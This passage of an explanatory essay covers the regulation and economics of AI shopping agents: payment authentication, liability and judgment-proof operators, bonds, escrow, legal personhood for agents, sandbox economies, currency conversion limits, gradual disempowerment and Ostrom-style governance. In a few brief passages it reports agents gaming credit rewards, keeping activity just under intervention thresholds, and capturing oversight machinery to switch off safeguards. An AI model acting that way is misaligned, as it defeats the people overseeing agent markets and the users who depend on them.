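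Payment authentication is even less settled. British rules on strong customer authentication require a payer to prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a password and a fingerprint, and to know the amount and the payee. An agent has no fingerprint, and when Marta gives her instructions she doesn't know the price or the shop. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests possible ways to comply. Marta could authenticate herself once and let the agent use a token afterwards, or she could put particular merchants on a trusted list. A list works for weekly groceries, but not when the agent is supposed to find her a new shop.

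The government has confirmed that it will remove the authentication requirements from statute so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). A Treasury consultation that closed on October 6 asked how consent, authentication and liability should change for agents. The new regime is due by the end of 2028, but Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* says that date could slip.

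Agents are reaching the market before the rules are settled. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that Meta announced Muse's British launch in November, shortly before the FCA warned technology firms that their agents might need authorisation. The FCA has also asked financial firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all (The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*). For perhaps two years, therefore, banks may differ on whether they accept such payments.

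### When the responsible party can't pay

Even clear liability fails to encourage precautions if the liable party has too little to lose. Suppose an operator's purchasing agent has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and $5,000 of testing would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10,000, so the testing is worth doing. But an operator with only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1,000 and it saves money by skipping the testing.

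The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. If p is the chance of harm, H its size, A the operator's assets and c the cost of care, care pays for the operator only if

p × min(A, H) ≥ c

Here the operator needs at least $500,000 at stake. Higher damages wouldn't help, because the operator couldn't pay them. A rich firm can also make itself judgment-proof by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns only $100,000.

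The liability rule matters somewhat when care reduces the risk without eliminating it. Suppose the test lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, where the operator pays for any harm, the test reduces its chance of having to pay by 0.8 percentage points, so it tests only if it has at least $625,000 in assets. Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing, so testing removes the full 1% chance of having to pay, and $500,000 is enough. But a court then has to decide what counts as careful testing of an agent, and there is little established practice to guide it.

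The next table compares what the party at risk expects to save by paying $5,000 for the earlier test that removes the risk entirely.

| Arrangement | Expected saving | Does testing pay? | Available to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with $100,000 | $1,000 | No | $100,000 |
| Operator that posts a $1,000,000 bond | $10,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can verify the test | $10,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
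| Full insurance, and the insurer can't | $0 | No | $1,000,000 |
| Liability for a rich developer or platform | $10,000 | Yes, if it can run or require the test | $1,000,000 |

A bond is money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent does harm. The drawback is the cost of tying up the money. If borrowing costs five percentage points more than the deposit earns, a $1,000,000 bond costs $50,000 a year, which is five times the expected harm if the 1% risk is also annual. Bonds make more sense for small risks that resolve quickly. At the same rate, a shop that deposits $300 for two weeks while Marta tries the bicycle pays about 58 cents.

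Escrow is simpler because it uses the buyer's own payment. The platform holds Marta's $290 until she has inspected the bicycle, so a shop that sent a cracked frame would not be paid. If she falsely claims that the frame was cracked, someone still has to judge the dispute. Escrow also covers no more than the price, so it could contribute at most $290 if the brakes fail and a cyclist needs $20,000 of treatment.

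Compulsory insurance gets victims paid, but it leads to more care only if insurers can see who has been careful and charge them less. Insurance is also harder to provide when operators share a model. If 1,000 operators each have an independent 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, an insurer should expect about $10 million of claims and will very rarely face more than $20 million. If they all run one model that fails everywhere at once, the expected claims are the same, but they come from a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill.

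### Making the developer or platform pay

Making the developer liable places responsibility on someone who has money and can change the model. It works badly when the fault lies in the operator's instructions, which the developer may never see. A developer also can't supervise users of a model it has released for anyone to download. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, as AIhub notes, but its revised product liability rules cover software. Those rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover losses from an agent's bad bargain.

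A platform or card network may be better placed than a developer to bear liability for an agent's errors, because it can refuse to admit a badly made agent. American Express would in effect accept this liability voluntarily under a protection it plans to offer. The protection would cover errors by registered agents and shield merchants from the resulting chargebacks, but treat a hijacked agent as ordinary fraud (Mușat, 2026, *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*). If its agents' errors become expensive, the company can tighten registration. The worry is that only a few very large firms could afford to make such a promise, and small agent makers would then need their permission to trade.

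This kind of scheme matters most when many people each lose a small amount. If agents overcharge a million buyers by $10 each, the buyers lose $10 million in total, but nobody pays a $50 court fee to recover $10. However clear the law is, the firm responsible keeps the money unless a platform refunds everyone automatically or someone brings a collective claim.

### Sellers who stake money on their claims

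A seller can also stake money on a particular statement, such as "this frame has no cracks", and lose it if the statement proves false. Suppose lying would raise the price by $120, and a buyer could prove the lie 60% of the time. A stake of $200 removes the expected gain, since 0.6 × $200 = $120. An honest seller who faces a 2% risk of a wrong verdict expects to lose only $4. A seller's willingness to stake the money is therefore some evidence that the statement is true.

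Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested staked claims in an experimental marketplace with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. Sellers could gain by promising more quality than they delivered, and staking limited this deception. This is encouraging because a seller can escape a bad rating by opening a new account, but would need a fresh stake each time. How well the result carries over to a live market depends on how claims are judged, since it is easier to verify that a product is cracked than that it "rides beautifully". A seller who expects a dispute over one sale in ten also has to price in the time its money is locked up.

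### When several agents contributed

Suppose Marta's agent hired a second agent to compare bicycles. That agent left the size out of its search, and the shop's agent described the frame as suitable for most adults. If any of the three agents had done better, the bicycle would fit. AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents, so the mandate may not show where the size was dropped. The DRCF, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, has warned that interactions between agents and "cascading errors may make it harder to establish responsibility". According to a brief from the computing society ACM, covered in Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, no existing case law settles whether the model's provider, the company deploying it or the user is responsible.

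Splitting liability equally among firms can remove every firm's reason to be careful. Suppose a type of mistake costs buyers $100 on average, and any one of five firms could prevent it for $30. If each firm pays a fifth of the damage, it would have to spend $30 to save $20, so none of them prevents the mistake. Charging the whole $100 to the firm that can prevent the mistake most cheaply would solve this, if a court can identify that firm.

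Insolvency complicates the split. If two operators are equally responsible for $1,000,000 of harm and one owns only $100,000, liability by share leaves the victim with $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either operator, so the solvent one pays the $900,000 that the other cannot. This protects the victim and gives solvent firms a reason to check whom their agents deal with, but it could also lead them to avoid all small suppliers, including careful ones.

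### Letting agents own money and be sued

Some lawyers would solve this problem by letting the agent itself hold assets and be sued. The victim could then collect from the account of the agent that made the deal, leaving the firms behind it to dispute responsibility among themselves. Maritime law similarly lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship and have it sold without first finding the owner. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein offer a more ambitious reason, arguing that AI systems that can own property and enforce contracts have more to gain from peaceful trade with people and more to lose from conflict. Their argument concerns systems with aims of their own that property could serve, so it has little bearing on a shopping agent with no such aims.

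In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic person". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

The judgment-proof problem is the main reason for caution about treating agents as separate legal persons. A firm worth $10 million might run 100 agents with $1,000 each. If the law treated each agent as a separate person and shielded its owner, a victim with a $1 million claim could collect only $1,000. With a 1% chance of harm, the firm would expect to lose $10, so it wouldn't spend $5,000 to prevent the harm. The firm could also delete an agent that had lost a case and start a copy. Lawmakers could require each agent to have enough capital or insurance, but most of the protection would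 then come from that money rather than from the agent's legal status. Registering agents to a legal owner would also give victims someone to sue.

In a narrower version that seems more defensible, the law could give each agent an account that victims claim against first, and leave the owner liable for the rest. A $1,000 account would cover the refund for Marta's bicycle without a lawsuit, and the cyclist with the $20,000 hospital bill could still sue the firm.

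## Separating agent markets from the human economy, and deciding who can change the rules

Giving each agent its own account caps what one agent can lose, but it does little to limit the damage when thousands of agents fail together. Limiting that damage means deciding how closely a whole market of agents connects to the money, goods and jobs that people depend on. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2025) calls such a market a sandbox economy and describes it along two dimensions. The first is origin, or whether someone designed the market or it arose by accident as people adopted agents. The second is permeability, or how much the agent market and the human economy can affect each other.

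| | Closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Vending-Bench Arena, where agents trade with simulated money | The Olympic Peninsula trial, where devices' bids changed real electricity bills |
| Accidental | Agents that can't open bank accounts and swap services only with one another | Agents that shop with people's own cards |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless someone intervenes, the agent market will emerge by accident and be highly permeable. They don't recommend closing it completely, because it would then be useless to people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this tension the leakage problem, since every channel that lets agents do something useful in the world can also spread a failure. Having people approve whatever crosses the boundary helps only while they can keep up.

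### Equal budgets, agent-only money and public goals

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving every user the same number of credits, a currency that only agents can spend. The agents would use them to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of resources by whether anyone would prefer someone else's share.

Suppose Marta and Ben each receive 100 credits and both want the last room in a hotel. The room is worth 70 credits to Marta and 50 to Ben. In a second-price auction, Marta gets it for 50 credits and has 50 left, while Ben keeps all 100. Ben has no reason to envy her, because he values the room plus 50 credits the same as the 100 credits he has. He also has more left to bid with next time.

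Equal budgets don't make agents equally skilled, and in Project Deal the stronger model got better prices. People without agents get nothing from the auction unless someone represents them. Budgets also stop being equal if rich users can buy more credits with dollars, so the scheme needs to block exchange between credits and ordinary money.

That barrier also helps contain losses. If agents trade only in credits, their losses reach people's bank accounts mainly through the exchange where credits are converted to dollars. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of this exchange. They also suggest using several separate currencies, so that a failure in one market is less likely to spread. Their model is community currencies, the local money that some towns and associations issue. One set of design principles they cite would ban conversion into other money, or at least keep it under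 a low limit.

Credits could also reward progress toward a public goal, in what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. They recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. A city might pay delivery agents one credit for every kilometre of van travel they save. The agents could earn credits by planning needlessly long routes and shortening them, so the city would need a baseline that the agents can't influence. Critics of mission-based policy complain that officials choose winners in advance and overlook harm to other goals. A market doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what earns a credit.

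### What a conversion limit contains and what it costs

Tomašev and colleagues give no figures for a limit on exchange, but a hypothetical market shows how one would work. Suppose 100,000 people each have an agent that trades in credits worth $1. Each agent holds 200 credits and can draw on $4,800 in a bank account. A false report then leads every agent to spend all its credits and all the money in the account on something worthless.

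Without a limit, the agents lose $500 million. If nobody can convert more than $100 a day, each agent loses at most $300 on the first day, or $30 million in total. The limit doesn't protect the $20 million already in credits, and each further day can add another $10 million in losses. But it gives people, who could never have reviewed the agents' trades, hours or days to notice the crash and close the exchange.

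The drawback is that trades needing fresh money can be delayed or fail. With no credits left, Marta couldn't pay for a $290 bicycle until the third day, and by then someone else might have bought it. The table assumes each failed trade would have created $20 of surplus.

| Daily limit per person | Loss in a one-day crash | Useful trades that fail each day | Surplus lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
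| None | $500 million | 0 | $0 |
| $300 | $50 million | 500 | $3.7 million |
| $100 | $30 million | 3,000 | $21.9 million |
| No conversion | $20 million | 20,000 | $146 million |

On these numbers, a $300 limit is worth having if it would stop such a crash even once a century. Tightening it to $100 saves another $20 million per crash but costs another $18 million a year, so it pays only if crashes happen almost every year. Some of the lost money goes to whoever sold the worthless goods, so society loses less than these users do, which further weakens the case for a tight limit.

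People would look for ways around the limit. A principal with ten accounts could convert ten times as much, so the limit has to apply to each person or firm. Agents could also buy phones with credits and resell them for dollars.

A limit on withdrawals would slow a run on the exchange but hurt honest sellers. At $100 a day, a shop that had earned 5,000 credits would need 50 days to convert them all to dollars. Traders who expected the exchange to close would also have a reason to withdraw early, which could start the run. And if ordinary shops copied their prices from the agent market, a crash could spread to them without any money moving between the agent market and the human economy.

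### Why nobody controls permeability alone

Money is only one of the links between the two economies. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* divides the boundary into six gates: legal standing, finance, digital platforms, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and jobs. Each gate can be open to some agents and closed to others. For example, if an agent can create other agents, a bank might let it make ordinary payments but refuse it credit unless a person co-signs.

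Different people control these gates, and their decisions can combine into a danger that none of them chose. In an example from Donnat, a trading firm removes the limits on its agent's trades and lets the agent deal in derivatives. The risk stays contained because the law still requires a human signature. Later, lawmakers let automated systems make binding commitments, and clearing houses start accepting the agent's trades directly. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they let the agent build up obligations to other firms faster than anyone can check them.

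Competition also pushes platforms to open to agents. Suppose ten platforms each gain $5 million by admitting agents, and each platform that does so adds $8 million of expected crash damage, which all ten share equally. A platform that opens gains $5 million and bears only $0.8 million of the damage it adds, so it is better off opening regardless of what the others do. But if all ten open, each gains $5 million and bears $8 million of damage, leaving it $3 million worse off than if all had stayed closed. Tomašev and colleagues accordingly describe permeability as a collective property, which people can change only by coordinating.

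Even a very large platform may be unable to keep AI agents out. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes how Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users, and won an order blocking it. On August 4, 2026, an appeals court vacated the order, reasoning that when the agent acts on the user's instructions, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The case continues.

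### What open agent markets could achieve

Separating agent markets from the human economy also means giving up some benefits. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes what people could gain from agents that can search, bargain and verify claims at almost no cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets help explain why firms exist. A company may employ its own designer partly because finding, hiring and checking a new freelancer for every job is expensive. If agents make this cheap, companies could buy more of what they now do themselves, and people could use market rules that were previously too demanding for them.

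Deferred acceptance, a matching method that makes it safe for applicants to rank their options honestly, works best if each person ranks all of them. Ranking 1,000 jobs takes about 8,500 comparisons, or about 12 hours at five seconds each. An agent could instead derive the ranking from a paragraph about what the job seeker wants, and Shahidi and colleagues expect employers' agents to do the same for candidates. But if an agent misread a job seeker, the mechanism would use the wrong ranking and match her to a job she doesn't want.

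Agents can also ask questions that people avoid. A job seeker may not ask about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every lawful question, her agent's question about leave reveals nothing about her. In bargaining, an agent can pursue many deals at once and start early, since running it costs little. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead.

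They don't predict that people will necessarily be better off. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which mostly didn't happen, and firms may respond to agents by making prices more confusing. Agents can also make applying for jobs so easy that employers get more applications than they can handle. (One of the five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in agents' access to platforms, though the chapter says the views are the authors' own.) Still, most of the benefits they describe need agents that can reach real employers, landlords and shops, so a closed market would lose them.

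### Markets that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, see a danger in deep integration even if no market crashes and every agent follows its instructions. They argue that markets serve people partly because firms depend on people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages as customers, so firms have to make things people want in order to earn money. The paper puts consumer spending at about 70% of the American economy and labour's share at about 60%. If agents do more of the work and more of the buying, firms will depend less on people as workers and customers.

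This can happen while people get richer. Suppose people account for 70% of all spending, their spending grows 3% a year, and total spending grows 10% a year. After 20 years, people spend 81% more than before, but their share of the total has fallen to 19%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people live well but have much less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

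Governments could become less responsive to people in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on workers needs those workers to be productive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to oil-rich states, which can more easily ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

### Ownership, taxes and political control

The first reply is that people who lose their wages can still own assets. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a self-described set of rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, argues that if people own the agents and the companies, what the agents earn is human income. Competition may force owners to let agents make every decision, but not to let them keep the money. The post therefore expects a small group of people, not the agents, to end up with power. This would do little to help Marta if she owns no shares.

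Ownership also doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner who can't tell whether an agent's investments are sensible also has less control in practice than in law.

Taxes on AI income could support people who own nothing, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests using the taxes to give everyone capital that they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, an income of $20,000 a year would require $400,000 of capital per person. Owning this capital would make people less dependent on each year's budget, but a later government could still change the law. Businesses might also move to countries with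 lower taxes, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues regard such measures mostly as stopgaps.

A third reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the process but omit the feedback that would slow it. People who are losing jobs and influence tend to organise, and societies have changed the course of earlier technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance weakens over time, because a strike achieves little once agents can do the strikers' work. If they are right, political control is most useful early. Exercising that control may not be peaceful, as Jedlička expects the conflict over AI to be a major disruption itself.

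None of these arguments rests on an experiment, and today's shopping agents are far from replacing most human labour or spending. To check whether the drift is happening, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. If either figure rose too fast, someone could tighten the gates, but only if they had the authority to do so.

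### Who may change the rules

Any fixed limit will need revising. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below the threshold that would trigger an intervention. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how groups handle this kind of problem by comparing fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their own users had managed, in some cases for centuries.

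Fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best fishing spots. Their cooperative began assigning starting spots by lottery and having each boat move to the next spot every day. The system took more than ten years of trial and error to get right. The lottery and rotation are a mechanism, and the cooperative that kept adjusting them is an institution.

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. In the credit market, the $300 limit is an operational rule. A collective-choice rule would determine who can change the limit, and a constitutional rule would determine who gets a say in such decisions. A fixed mechanism, such as the governance graph used to fine colluding firms, whose thresholds were fixed, has only operational rules.

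Ostrom found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share. The second column of the table lists what each could mean in an agent market.

| Ostrom's principle | Possible form in an agent market |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Every agent has a registered owner |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Groceries and derivatives have different limits |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Users vote on limits or elect people who do |
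| Monitors answer to the users | Users can dismiss the auditors |
| Penalties that start small | Warnings come before suspensions |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Marta can get a quick ruling on a $290 bicycle |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | The law lets groups of users bargain with platforms |
| Smaller systems within larger ones | A city's market sets its own rules within national ones |

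Many of Ostrom's systems were small and their users knew one another, so the principles may not carry over to millions of strangers whose agents can copy themselves. Votes would have to belong to people or firms, because otherwise anyone could win by starting more agents. People would also have to cast the votes themselves. If one company supplied agents to 60% of users and the agents voted for them, that company could decide every question without creating any false identities. Having people vote is practical because they would only need to consider a few rule changes a year, perhaps four, rather than review a million trades a day.

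Platforms can act much faster and see every trade, but they also gain by setting rules in their own favour. Manchon cites an Oxford study of 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly earnings, before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures. Passengers and drivers each saw only one side of a trip, so neither could easily tell how the algorithm had changed the split of the fare.

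Regulators have less to gain from a particular rule, but they are slow and may depend on the largest suppliers for expertise. Shahidi and colleagues warn that captured regulation could entrench those suppliers. Safety certification is a likely target for capture. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so Tomašev and colleagues want certificates that let safer agents charge more. A supplier that helped write the standard could make passing it depend on tools that only it owns. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for separating powers in agent economies, designing a certificate that doesn't penalise those who comply is an open problem.

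It seems sensible to divide these powers according to the cost of a mistake. With the $300 limit, closing the exchange for a day by mistake would lose $400,000 of surplus, while leaving it open during a crash could cost another $30 million. The platform could therefore be allowed to tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after two weeks unless a regulator or the users' representatives confirmed it. This expiry would also make it harder to use an "emergency" to shut out a competitor. Loosening a limit can usually wait, so it could require the same approval in advance.

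Secrecy is harder to reconcile with Ostrom's principles. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers for intervention so that agents can't game them, but users can't easily judge or change a rule they aren't allowed to see. As a compromise, users could approve the rule's purpose and the largest permitted penalty, while independent auditors choose the exact trigger. The auditors would then become targets for capture, as would anyone who ran the central registry or the emergency brakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or a group of agents who captured this machinery could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others, and they recommend having several independent overseers.

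Users who can leave have some protection even without a vote. Shahidi and colleagues contrast agents that users bring with them to "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent is convenient and may work better on that platform, but Marta can't take it to a competitor. If her preferences, ratings and credits are also stuck there, the platform can change the rules against her without losing her business. Bringing her own agent would give her some leverage, and the case between Amazon and Perplexity may help decide whether American shoppers have that option.
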